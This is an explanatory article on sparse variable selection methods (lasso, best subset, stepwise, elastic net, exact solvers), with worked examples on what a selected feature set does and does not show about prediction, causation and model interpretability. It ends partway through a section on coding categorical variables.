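# Sparse feature selection and the inspectability of learned models

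## What sparse selection is and what can be claimed for its result

Sparse selection means keeping only a few of many candidate variables in a statistical model. Statisticians tend to call it variable selection, and machine learning researchers call it feature selection. It developed around tables of data, such as gene measurements or word counts. Researchers now also apply it to the inner workings of neural networks, hoping that a short list of variables will let people see what a trained AI system is doing.

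A hospital might have tumour scans from 100 patients and a single score for how each patient fared afterwards. Software computes 1,000 measurements from each scan, such as size, brightness and many kinds of texture. A selection method then picks six of these measurements, giving the hospital a six-term formula that predicts a new patient's score.

The hospital example is invented, but similar studies are common. The lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, kept 9 of 960 image measurements in *A Machine Learning-Based Radiomics Model for the Differential Diagnosis*, a study of thyroid nodules, and 12 of 1,036 in *Predicting immunotherapy response in stage III-IV non-small cell lung cancer*.

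### The linear model and its zeros

Write $y$ for the column of 100 outcomes and $X$ for the table of measurements, with 100 rows and 1,000 columns. The linear model is

$$y = X\beta + \varepsilon$$

where $\beta$, the coefficient vector, holds one number for each candidate, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, the part of the outcome that the candidates do not account for. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the amount by which the prediction moves when measurement $j$ rises by one unit and the others stay put.

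A candidate with a coefficient of zero drops out of the formula. The selected set contains the candidates with nonzero coefficients, and L0 is the number of candidates in that set. For example, the vector (0, 1.5, 0, 0, −2) has an L0 of 2, and its selected set is the second and fifth candidates. A vector is sparse when most of its entries are exactly zero. An entry close to zero doesn't count, because the hospital still has to take a measurement whose coefficient is 0.001.

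Sparse selection involves two coefficient vectors. The true vector belongs to the process that generated the data and is known only in simulations. The other is the estimate that a method computes from data on 100 patients. Many errors in interpreting a selected set of features come from mistaking the estimate for the true vector.

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives three reasons for wanting a short list of variables: better prediction, cheaper prediction and a better understanding of the process behind the data. Prediction is cheaper, for example, when each variable is a laboratory test and fewer tests are needed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) adds a legal reason, since European data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for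 a purpose.

The gain in prediction comes from less overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the sample. With 1,000 coefficients and 100 patients, infinitely many coefficient vectors usually reproduce all 100 outcomes exactly, and the same would be true if the outcomes were random numbers. Such a fit is useless for predicting a new patient's outcome. However, a model with fewer variables is not always right. Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *Variable or Feature Selection for Regression and Classification* (2019) notes that sometimes every variable matters, and that this is especially likely when experts chose the candidates.

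Selection has to be automatic, and the method has to avoid trying every subset, because there are too many. Each candidate is either in or out, so $p$ candidates have $2^p$ possible subsets. Ten candidates give 1,024 subsets and a thousand give about $10^{301}$. Even if the hospital knew that it wanted exactly six of the thousand, there would be about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ subsets to compare, and a computer that fitted a million models a second would need 43 years.

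### Five claims about six variables

The hospital might make any of the following claims about its six measurements. Each claim needs its own test, but people often move from one claim to another without noticing.

- The set predicts well. Test: measure the model's error on cases that played no part in the selection or the fitting.
- It is the set in the true model (statisticians call this recovery). Test: compare it with the nonzero coefficients of the process that generated the data, which usually means a simulation.
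- Its members are causes in the world. Test: change one of them by intervention, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the outcome changes.
- Its members are what a trained network uses. Test: alter those quantities in the network's input or inside the network, and see whether its output changes.
- A person can inspect it. Test: show people the variables and coefficients, and measure how well they predict the model's output, find its errors or find what it relies on.

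Some arithmetic on the hospital's data shows that the prediction claim can hold while the rest fail. Suppose that tumour volume is the only one of the 1,000 candidates that drives the outcome, and that the score is 2 × volume plus noise. If volume has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 4, the score has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8, and no model can predict more than half of that variance. Suppose also that 200 of the texture measurements are near copies of volume, each equal to volume plus its own small error with a variance of 0.06. The remaining 799 candidates are unrelated to anything. A crude selection method ranks the candidates by their correlation with the score, keeps the top six, and predicts from their average.

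The true correlation with the score is 0.71 for volume and 0.69 for each copy. In a sample of 100 patients, the gap between a copy's correlation and volume's varies by nearly as much as its true size, so roughly one copy in nine correlates better with the score than volume does by chance. About twenty copies therefore rank above volume, and the best six fill all six places.

The formula predicts almost as well as any formula could. The errors of the six copies mostly average out (0.06 / 6 = 0.01), and the average accounts for 4 / (8 × 1.01), or 49.5%, of the variance among new patients, against 50% for volume itself. But the selection fails completely at recovery, because the true set contains only volume, which was not selected.

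The six texture readings are not causes either. Smoothing the scans changes all six, but no patient fares any differently. If the hospital also has a neural network that predicts the score directly from the scan using the tumour's outline, the same smoothing won't change the network's output, because it leaves the outline unchanged. The selection could not have revealed that the network doesn't depend on the six readings, since it used the patients' scores and no data from the network.

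Sparse selection only partly helps with inspection. A doctor with a calculator can work out the prediction from six numbers, which nobody would do with 1,000. But the list of six features doesn't show what the model relies on, which is arguably the reason for inspecting it. A doctor who reads the names of six texture measurements will conclude that the formula measures texture, and will look for its mistakes in the wrong place.

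*Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics* (Putz and Fietkau, 2021) recounts the history of the best-known formula in radiomics, the field that computes numerical features from medical scans. In 2014, Aerts and colleagues cut 440 image features down to four and fitted them to the survival of 422 lung cancer patients. The formula then predicted survival in several outside groups of patients, a stronger test than most selected feature sets face. In *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development* (2019), Welch and colleagues scrambled the intensities inside the images, which destroys all texture but keeps the tumour's outline. On head and neck cancers, the formula scored 0.64 on the C-index (the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5) with both real and scrambled images. Tumour volume alone also scored 0.64. Three of the four features largely measured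 volume, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.99.

One of those features was called energy and classed as a measure of intensity. It adds up the squared brightness of every point in the tumour, so it increases with the size of the tumour and the resolution of the scan, though its name doesn't suggest this. Putz and Fietkau acknowledge that the original team had compared its formula with volume and found a small gain from combining them (0.65 against 0.63 in one group of patients), that the two teams used different software, and that the fourth feature, compactness, did carry information of its own.

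A hidden common factor of this sort need not be rare. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested 47 published gene lists, many of which researchers had put forward as evidence about what drives breast cancer. Twenty-eight did not predict survival significantly better than random gene lists of the same length. A list of genes that respond to laughter after a meal was also significantly associated with survival. The explanation was cell proliferation, since 58% of the genes on the chip correlated with an index of it and adjusting for that index removed almost all of the association with survival.

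Because so many variables can stand in for one another, accurate prediction is weak evidence about which ones matter. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, demonstrated this with gene measurements from 102 men, half of whom had prostate cancer. He used a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It is not a sparse selector, but the same lesson applies to sparse selection. The first forest used 348 of the 6,033 genes and made one error on 51 test patients. Efron removed those 348 genes and trained a new forest, which used 364 others and made no errors. After he removed those too, a third forest made one error.

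Even a claim about prediction should specify the data it covers. When Efron trained on the men with the lowest ID numbers and tested on those with the highest, instead of splitting them at random, the error rate rose from 2% to 24%. He suspected that the study's methods had changed slightly over time. The two lasso studies differ in how much performance dropped beyond the training data. Both report the AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one. The thyroid formula's AUC fell from 0.794 on the training data to 0.668 on outside patients with a different scanner, while the lung cancer formula's barely changed (0.835 and 0.833).

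The claim a researcher needs depends on the purpose of the selection, and different purposes can conflict. *Variable selection from random forests* separates two aims in work on genes. A biologist looking for leads wants every gene related to the disease, including those that duplicate one another. A clinic that wants a cheap diagnostic test needs the smallest set of genes that predicts the disease. That set should exclude duplicates, so it would omit most of the genes the biologist wants.

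### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron's output is called its activation. For example, suppose a neuron has weights 0.5 and −2 and a constant of 1. For the inputs 3 and 1, the sum is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, so the activation is 0.5. For the inputs 3 and 2, the sum is 1.5 − 4 + 1 = −1.5, so the activation is 0.

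Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the raw data as input, the second takes the activations of the first, and so on until the last layer gives the prediction. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the predictions fit the training examples. After that the weights stay fixed, but the activations still depend on the input.

A layer of 1,000 neurons that feeds another layer of 1,000 needs a million weights. When Efron tried a network on the same 102 men, the software listed 780,736 parameters, which would take a person nine days to look at, at one per second.

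More time to inspect the network would not solve the problem, however. Each coefficient in a linear model has a meaning by itself because its effect on the prediction does not depend on the other measurements. In a network, the effect of a weight depends on the weights before and after it and on which neurons are at zero for the given input. Neurons also have no predefined meaning, unlike a measurement such as tumour volume, which a doctor understands before any model exists.

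Selection can also be applied here, with neurons or the units of a sparse autoencoder as the candidates. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first network's activations using a few active units at a time.

### Where the hope of readable models comes from

In statistics, the hope that sparse selection will make models interpretable is at least as old as the lasso. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, wrote that the method tends to set some coefficients to exactly 0 and "hence gives interpretable models". He contrasted it with ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without removing any. In his main example, the lasso kept three of eight clinical measurements on men with prostate cancer: the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate, and whether the cancer had reached the seminal vesicles. The lasso shortened the list,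 but a urologist could understand the measurements on it because the candidates were already understandable before selection.

Machine learning researchers adopted the idea and turned it into a number to optimise. L0 is easy to count and understanding is hard to measure, so they came to use the count as a substitute for understanding. Vidal and Ferry still describe simplicity as a widely used "proxy" for transparency. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) repeats a psychological argument for this, that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, a figure from George Miller's 1956 work. The same paper then weakens the link between a model's sparsity and how easily people understand it, because a model with many terms can still yield an explanation of one to three features for one person's decision. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable,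 Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) restates the hope in nearly its original form, that fewer features make a model's reasoning easier for a human to follow.

Researchers have questioned for years how far sparsity makes a model interpretable. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013), which itself proposes very sparse models, calls sparsity only one aspect of interpretability. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) adds the condition that the practitioner has reason to believe the underlying relationship is sparse. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (2019) raises a more serious problem for the whole approach by pointing out that practitioners, when asked, do not clearly find sparse models more interpretable.

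Results inside neural networks have been mixed so far. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) tested the idea on attention, the numbers a language model uses to weight different positions in a text. Forcing most of these numbers to zero did not identify a small set of influential input words, and may have made attention a worse guide to the model's behaviour. A likely reason is that the activation at each position already mixes information from many words, so even a few positions can depend on many words.

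*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) counted a weight as interpretable only if a description of it held up on ten fresh slices of data. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse language models passed, against about 1% in a dense model of comparable size. The sparse models did much better, but about 85% or more of their nonzero weights still had no description that passed.

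## How the selection methods choose variables

The most direct way to get a short list is to fix its length at $k$ variables and look for the $k$ that fit the data best. Statisticians call this best subset selection, and write it as

$$\min_{\beta}\ \|y - X\beta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\beta\|_0 \le k$$

where $\|y - X\beta\|^2$ is the sum of squared errors and $\|\beta\|_0$ is the L0 of the coefficient vector.

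Suppose four candidate variables have orthonormal columns, meaning that each column has length 1 and the product $x_j^\top x_k$ of any two different columns is 0. Least squares, which minimises the squared error without limiting the coefficients, gives them the coefficients 3, 1.5, −0.8 and 0.2. Because the columns are orthonormal, changing one coefficient does not affect the best value of the others, and moving a coefficient by $d$ from its least-squares value adds $d^2$ to the squared error. Dropping a variable sets its coefficient to 0, which adds 9, 2.25, 0.64 or 0.04 to the squared error, depending on the variable. The best subset of size two therefore keeps the two coefficients that are largest in absolute value. Its coefficients are 3, 1.5, 0 and 0, and its squared error is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 higher than that of least squares.

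### Searching without trying every subset

Variables in real data are correlated, so the value of each one depends on which others are in the model, and sorting the coefficients by size no longer finds the best subset. Best subset selection is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the number of candidates. But many cases are much easier than the worst one. Branch and bound takes advantage of this by splitting the subsets into groups and discarding a group once it has shown that no member can beat the best subset found so far.

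The four candidates form six pairs. Suppose the search has found the pair of variables 1 and 2, which has an extra error of 0.68. A model with all three variables other than 1 has an extra error of 9, and no pair of those three can have a smaller one, so the search can rule out all three pairs without fitting them. Any model without variable 2 has an extra error of at least 2.25, which rules out two more pairs. This leaves only the pair of variables 1 and 2, which is therefore the best.

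The R package leaps, which uses this kind of bound, becomes impractical at about 30 candidates. The bound also fails when candidates outnumber patients. If the hospital leaves out one of its 1,000 measurements, the other 999 can still fit 100 outcomes exactly, so the bound is zero and eliminates nothing.

Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, revived the method by handing it to mixed-integer solvers, general-purpose programs for problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. They gave each candidate a switch $z_j$ that is either 0 or 1, and added two rules:

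$$-M z_j \le \beta_j \le M z_j, \qquad \sum_j z_j \le k$$

When a coefficient's switch is 0, the coefficient must be 0. When the switch is 1, the coefficient can lie anywhere between $-M$ and $M$. $M$ must be at least as large as the largest coefficient, in absolute value, in the solution, which nobody knows in advance. If $M$ is too small, the solver may miss the best solution because it lies outside these limits.

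To get a lower bound on the error, the solver lets the switches take fractional values such as 0.3, which makes the problem easy to solve. The rules then require only that no coefficient is larger than $M$ in absolute value and that the absolute values add up to at most $Mk$. The second limit is the kind that defines the lasso, so the exact method solves a close relative of the lasso to work out how good the subsets in a group could be.

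Newer solvers tighten the bound with a ridge penalty, which adds $\lambda_2\beta_j^2$ for each coefficient. *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (Lucas, Meng and Mazumder, 2026) instead uses $\lambda_2\beta_j^2/z_j$, where $z_j$ is the coefficient's switch. This penalty is the same when the switch is at 1 but twice as large when it is at 0.5, so fractional switches offer less of an advantage.

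The solver tracks the best subset found so far and a lower bound on the objective value of any subset. The optimality gap is the difference between the current subset's objective value and this bound, and the search is complete when the gap reaches zero. If a user stops early, the gap shows how far the current subset's objective value could be from the best possible. The faster methods below do not provide this information.

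### Adding one variable at a time

Forward stepwise selection starts with no variables. At each step it adds the one that reduces the squared error most, refits all the coefficients by least squares, and continues until the list is long enough. If $r$ is the current residual (the outcomes minus the predictions), the method adds the variable with the largest value of

$$\frac{|x_j^\top r|}{\|\tilde{x}_j\|}$$

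where $\tilde{x}_j$ is the part of column $j$ that the variables already in the model cannot reproduce.

Orthogonal matching pursuit, which comes from signal processing, also refits by least squares after each addition. It scales all columns to the same length and adds the variable with the largest $|x_j^\top r|$. Its choice can differ from that of stepwise selection when a candidate nearly duplicates the variables already chosen, because stepwise selection scales up the small part of the candidate that is new before comparing it with the residual.

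Neither method removes a variable after choosing it, and an early choice can be wrong. For example, the outcome might be exactly $x_1 + x_2$, where the two columns are orthogonal and have length 1. A third column, also of length 1, is $0.6x_1 + 0.6x_2$ plus a component orthogonal to both. Its inner product with the outcome is 1.2, compared with 1 for each of the true variables, so both methods choose it first. After two steps they have chosen the third variable and one of the true ones, which leaves 22% of the outcome's squared length unexplained, while the best subset of size two, $x_1$ and $x_2$, explains all of it.

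### The lasso

The lasso replaces the limit on the number of coefficients with a charge on their size:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|y - X\beta\|^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_1$$

Here $\|\beta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. This objective is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and an algorithm that keeps going downhill reaches it.

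It is not obvious why charging for size should produce exact zeros. Suppose that a coefficient is at zero and moves to a small value $\delta$ in the helpful direction. The error term falls by about $\delta|x_j^\top r|$ and the penalty rises by $\lambda\delta$. The move is worthwhile only if $|x_j^\top r|$ is greater than $\lambda$. At the solution $\hat\beta$, with $r = y - X\hat\beta$, every variable therefore satisfies one of two conditions:

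$$x_j^\top r = \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat\beta_j)\ \text{ if } \hat\beta_j \ne 0, \qquad |x_j^\top r| \le \lambda\ \text{ if } \hat\beta_j = 0$$

When the columns are standardised, $x_j^\top r$ is proportional to the correlation between the variable and the residual. A variable stays out of the model as long as this correlation is too weak for the improvement in fit to exceed the penalty. Ridge regression does not exclude variables this way, because its penalty on a small coefficient of size $\delta$ is proportional to $\delta^2$, which is negligible next to $\delta|x_j^\top r|$. Any remaining correlation therefore moves the coefficient away from zero.

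With orthonormal columns, the optimality conditions give the lasso solution directly. Each least-squares coefficient moves towards zero by $\lambda$, or becomes zero if its absolute value is $\lambda$ or less. With $\lambda = 1$, the coefficients 3, 1.5, −0.8 and 0.2 become 2, 0.5, 0 and 0. Each column's inner product with the residual is then 1, 1, −0.8 and 0.2 respectively, which in absolute value equals $\lambda$ for the two selected variables and is below $\lambda$ for the two excluded ones.

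When the columns overlap, software usually applies the same operation to one coefficient at a time, a procedure called coordinate descent. For columns of length 1, the update is

$$\beta_j \leftarrow S\big(x_j^\top r^{(j)},\ \lambda\big), \qquad S(a, \lambda) = \mathrm{sign}(a)\max(|a| - \lambda,\ 0)$$

where $r^{(j)}$ is the residual that the model would have without variable $j$. The algorithm cycles through the variables until nothing changes.

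Suppose two columns have a product of 0.5 with each other, and products of 3 and 1.8 with the outcome. With $\lambda = 1$ and both coefficients starting at zero, the first update gives $\beta_1 = 3 - 1 = 2$. The second variable's product with the residual is now $1.8 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0.8$, which is less than 1, so $\beta_2$ stays at zero. Another cycle changes nothing, so the solution is $\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_2 = 0$. The second variable would have passed the threshold by itself, but much of its correlation with the outcome came from its overlap with the first.

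In practice, software solves the lasso for a sequence of $\lambda$ values rather than just one. It starts at the largest value of $|x_j^\top y|$, where every coefficient is zero, and lowers $\lambda$ in steps, using each solution as the starting point for the next. In the two-variable example, the first variable enters at $\lambda = 3$ and the second at 0.6. In the orthonormal example, the four variables enter at 3, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The path ends at $\lambda = 0$ with the least-squares solution.

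The lasso can partly undo an early mistake as the penalty $\lambda$ decreases. In the example where stepwise selection went wrong, the wrong variable also enters the lasso first. Its coefficient reaches 0.5 at $\lambda = 0.7$, where the two true variables enter. By $\lambda = 0.07$, its coefficient has fallen to 0.05, while theirs have risen to 0.9.

The lasso path is fast to compute. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, timed all three methods on 500 observations of 100 variables. The lasso took about 0.01 seconds for 100 values of $\lambda$, and stepwise selection took 0.8 seconds for up to 50 variables. Best subset selection took about two hours with a limit of three minutes per subset size, and the solver proved only about 18 of the 50 solutions optimal.

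### Selection and shrinkage

Best subset selection and the lasso kept the same two variables in the orthonormal example but gave them different coefficients. Selection means deciding which coefficients are zero, and shrinkage means pulling the others towards zero. Best subset selection only selects, ridge regression only shrinks, and the lasso does both with one setting.

Shrinkage can reduce error when the estimates are noisy. The table compares the methods in two extreme cases, one where the least-squares coefficients equal the true ones and one where all four true coefficients are zero, so the estimates are pure noise. The error is the sum of squared differences between a method's coefficients and the true ones. For orthonormal columns, this equals the squared error in predicting the noise-free outcomes.

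| Method | Coefficients | Error if the least-squares values are true | Error if all true values are zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3, 1.5, −0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 11.93 |
| Best subset of size two | 3, 1.5, 0, 0 | 0.68 | 11.25 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 1$ | 2, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2.68 | 4.25 |
| Ridge, penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ | 1.5, 0.75, −0.4, 0.1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

In the noise-free case, best subset selection beats the lasso and ridge regression. In the pure-noise case, its error of 11.25 is the largest any pair of variables could have produced, because it picked the two that noise had inflated most. Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu (2017) make the general point in *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* that when nothing is related to the outcome, the best subset of size $k$ predicts worse than any other least-squares fit with at most $k$ variables.

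The single setting also explains why the lasso often returns long lists of variables. To exclude the third variable, whose coefficient is −0.8, $\lambda$ must be at least 0.8, which also shrinks each large coefficient by at least 0.8. If the variables with large coefficients matter for prediction, a lower $\lambda$ may predict better even though it lets in variables that do not belong.

Two methods control selection and shrinkage separately. The relaxed lasso uses the lasso to choose the variables, refits them by least squares, and takes a weighted average of the two sets of coefficients. In the example, equal weights give coefficients of 2.5, 1, 0 and 0. Mazumder and his co-authors kept the limit of $k$ variables and added a penalty on coefficient size, so one setting limits the number of variables and another controls the shrinkage.

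### The elastic net and other penalties

The elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|y - X\beta\|^2 + \lambda_1\|\beta\|_1 + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\|\beta\|^2$$

With $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, the elastic net coefficients in the orthonormal example are 1, 0.25, 0 and 0, half the lasso values. The ridge term is added because of how it handles duplicate columns. Suppose that two columns are identical and their coefficients must sum to 2. The lasso penalty is the same for 2 and 0 as for 1 and 1, so both splits give the same value of the lasso objective. The sum of squares is 4 for the uneven split and 2 for the even one, so the elastic net divides the coefficient equally. This suits the biologist looking for leads, but not the clinic that wants a cheap test. The elastic net can also select more variables than there are patients, which the lasso normally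 cannot.

Other methods try to keep the lasso's zeros while shrinking large coefficients less. The adaptive lasso divides the penalty on each coefficient by the size of a first estimate. With least-squares values as the first estimates and $\lambda = 1$, the coefficients in the example become 2.67, 0.83, 0, 0. Non-convex penalties, such as the minimax concave penalty (MCP) and smoothly clipped absolute deviation (SCAD), stop increasing once a coefficient passes a certain size. One version of MCP gives 3, 1, 0, 0. However, these penalties produce an objective with several local minima, and the usual algorithms do not guarantee that they have found the lowest. Spike-and-slab priors give each coefficient some prior probability of being zero (the spike) and otherwise draw it from a wide distribution (the slab). The data then yield a probability that each variable belongs in the model. Computing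 this exactly means summing over all $2^p$ subsets, so in practice researchers approximate it.

The lasso also gives the most probable coefficients under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, while ridge regression does so under a bell-shaped prior, as Soh, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Variational Garrote for Statistical Physics-based Sparse and Robust Variable Selection*. Their own method gives each variable an on-off switch and estimates the probability that it is on. It selected variables more consistently than the lasso on simulated data with 256 independent variables and 256 observations, but they did not compare it with best subset selection or a non-convex penalty. In their lasso fits, the irrelevant coefficients were close to zero but not exactly zero, which they attributed to noise and numerical precision, so they had to choose a cut-off. Coordinate descent avoids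 this because its update sets coefficients to exactly zero.

### Selecting the terms of an equation

The candidate variables can also be terms computed from measurements. *Discovering Governing Equations from Data by Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2016) uses selection to find the equations that describe how a system changes over time. The data are the system's state at many moments and its rate of change at each. The method computes a library of terms from the state variables, such as $x$, $xy$ and $z^2$, and makes each term a column of $X$. The rate of change is the outcome, and the selected terms with their coefficients form the equation.

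Their best-known test case is the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in a heated fluid whose motion is chaotic:

$$\dot{x} = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

The three equations have seven terms in total when multiplied out. The library contained all products of $x$, $y$ and $z$ up to the fifth degree, which makes 56 terms including the constant, or 168 possible coefficients for the three equations. In the correct equations, 161 of these coefficients are zero.

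The selection step is repeated thresholded least squares. It fits all terms by least squares, sets every coefficient below a cut-off to zero, refits the remaining terms, and repeats this until the list stops changing. The repetition matters because removing one term changes the coefficients of others. Suppose the cut-off is 0.3 and the first fit gives coefficients of 2, 0.25 and 0.35. The columns have length 1, the second and third have an inner product of −0.6, and the first is orthogonal to both. The first round removes the second term, and refitting changes the third coefficient to 0.35 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.2, so the next round removes the third term too. The surviving coefficient is an ordinary least-squares estimate, with no shrinkage.

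On the Lorenz data, the method found the seven terms and estimated their coefficients closely. This is recovery in the strict sense, but the test was favourable. The library contained every true term, and the researchers added noise to exact rates of change, whereas someone with real measurements usually has to estimate those rates first. Exact solvers can also do the selection. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) cites two projects that applied mixed-integer methods to nonlinear dynamical systems.

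### Which method does better at which noise level

The orthonormal example suggests that best subset selection should do better than the alternatives when noise is low and worse when it is high. Published comparisons mostly agree, although the first ones seemed to favour best subset selection in every setting.

Bertsimas, King and Mazumder simulated data with 500 observations and 100 correlated variables, ten of which affected the outcome. Best subset selection gave the most accurate predictions in nearly all their settings. An MCP-type method came close, the lasso came third and selected many more variables, and stepwise selection was worst. Hastie and his co-authors repeated and extended the simulations because they doubted that the noise levels were realistic.

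The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of the true signal divided by the variance of the noise. At a given SNR, no model can explain more than SNR / (1 + SNR) of the variance in the outcome. For the hospital's score, the SNR was 1, so the limit was 50%. The first simulations used SNRs of about 2 to 10, which put the limit between 67% and 91%. Hastie and colleagues report that, in their experience, explaining even 50% of the variance is rare with noisy observational data, and 20%, which corresponds to an SNR of 0.25, may be more typical.

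The SNRs tested ranged from 0.05 to 6. With 100 observations and ten variables, the lasso predicted better than best subset selection below an SNR of about 1.22 and worse above it. With 500 observations and 100 variables, the crossover came at about 0.42. With 1,000 variables and at most 100 observations, which is closer to the hospital's situation, best subset selection often did not overtake the lasso at any SNR tested, though the three-minute limit may have hurt its results.

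Stepwise selection performed about as well as best subset selection throughout. It did poorly in the earlier study because the researchers chose its number of variables with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a formula that penalizes each added variable, but used a separate validation set for the other methods. Once every method used validation data, the difference in performance largely disappeared. The result of comparing selection methods can therefore depend on how each one sets the number of variables.

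The relaxed lasso did best overall. It matched the lasso at low SNRs and best subset selection at high ones, and it selected about as few variables as best subset selection except when noise was high. Its two settings have to be tuned together. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder had earlier chosen $\lambda$ for the ordinary lasso and then refitted the selected variables by least squares. This made predictions worse, probably because the lasso had already selected too many variables.

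Searching more thoroughly gives a method more chances to fit noise. Effective degrees of freedom measure this as how closely the fitted values follow the outcomes in the sample. For the lasso, they equal the expected number of selected variables. For best subset selection, they can be much larger than $k$, the number of variables selected, because the search also adapts to the data. A model with six variables found by searching a thousand can overfit far more than a model with six variables fixed in advance.

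The methods rank differently when the aim is to find the right variables rather than to predict well. In *Sparse regression*, Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2019) counted how many true variables each method found and what share of its selections were irrelevant. At least 80% of the variables selected by lasso-based methods were irrelevant, compared with roughly 15% to 30% for MCP and SCAD. Best subset selection and a relaxed version of it made the fewest false selections, and when noise was low, their share of irrelevant variables fell towards zero as the sample grew.

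The 80% figure does not hold for every use of the lasso. In simulations with few variables, *What is in the model?* (2025) found that the share of false selections never fell below 30% when $\lambda$ was set by cross-validation, which scores a model on held-out parts of the data. The share fell as low as 10% when AIC set $\lambda$, and as low as 3% with stepwise selection. But the cross-validated lasso found more of the true variables in small samples, while stepwise selection with a stricter criterion consistently missed more of them than the other methods.

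Best subset selection loses accuracy when noise is high, but adding shrinkage recovers much of it. In simulations with 40 observations and 60 variables, five of which affected the outcome, the lasso models that predicted best kept between 11 and 20 variables on average. Best subset selection with a separate shrinkage setting predicted about as well as the better of lasso and ridge regression in the noisy cases and used fewer variables than the lasso. Mazumder and his co-authors did not aim to recover exactly the five true variables, which may be statistically impossible with so much noise.

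### What exact solvers can now do

In 2015, mixed-integer solvers could prove a subset optimal within minutes for problems with hundreds of candidate variables and thousands of observations. With thousands of candidates and only 50 or 100 observations, they found good subsets in minutes but took hours to prove them optimal. Bertsimas and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse High-Dimensional Regression*, reported solving problems with 100,000 or more candidates and as many observations. They also found that the problem abruptly became easy, both statistically and computationally, once the sample passed a certain size.

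Much of the progress since then has come from graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out the same operation on many numbers at once. Solvers of 2025 and early 2026 used GPUs to compute the lower bound for one group of subsets at a time. One of these solvers, from Liu, Lodi and Shafiee (2026), *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs*, was often 10 to 100 times faster than the commercial solvers Gurobi and MOSEK on problems that all three could finish. In 2026, two teams processed many groups together, which is faster still.

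Even with this batch processing turned off, Lucas and colleagues solved simulated problems with 100,000 candidate variables and 10,000 observations to an optimality gap below 1% in 257 seconds on average. An earlier specialised solver took 1,514 seconds, and the commercial programs ran out of memory. Lucas and colleagues chose the penalty settings with the help of the true coefficients, which ordinary users don't have, so these times are a poor guide to how long a complete analysis would take.

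Noise was still a serious obstacle. With 30,000 candidates and 3,000 observations, their solver needed 217 seconds at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. At a ratio of 0.5, it had not finished after four hours, when it had worked through 100,362 groups of subsets. Having more true variables also slowed it down. At a fixed noise level, going from five to 20 raised the time from 19 seconds to 1,481.

Liu and Lodi's solver closed the gap on every problem they reported, each with a fixed ridge penalty and a fixed bound on the coefficients. In one series, the solver had to choose ten strongly correlated candidates to predict a yes-or-no outcome, with as many observations as candidates. It took 101 seconds with 16,000 candidates, but with 500 it took 4,348 seconds and examined 3.8 million groups of subsets. The smaller problem was harder, probably because many subsets fit 500 observations almost equally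 well, so the solver can discard few groups early.

A solver can find the best set of variables, or one close to it, before it proves that no better set exists, so the proof matters less for choosing variables than running times suggest. On a drug discovery dataset with 89,989 candidate variables, Liu and Lodi proved which set of 45 was best in 37 minutes. Gurobi had not finished after three hours, but the gap between its best solution and its bound on the optimum was down to 0.17%. In 2015, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder reported that their solver found the best subset for a diabetes dataset in a very small fraction of the running time and spent the rest proving it was the best.

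## How the candidates are coded, and whether a short list is plausible

A proof that a subset is best holds only for the columns the user gave the solver. Analysts can usually code the same information in several ways, and a model that needs few columns in one coding may need many in another.

### One model in two codings

Suppose the patients come from three clinics, ten from each, and the average outcome is 0 at the first clinic and 5 at the other two. A regression can't use a clinic's name, so the analyst replaces it with indicators, columns that are 1 for patients from a given clinic and 0 for everyone else. The three indicators add up to 1 in every row, which makes one of them redundant if the regression has a constant, so analysts normally drop one. The clinic without an indicator is the baseline. The constant is the baseline's average outcome, and each coefficient is the difference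 between another clinic's average and the baseline's.

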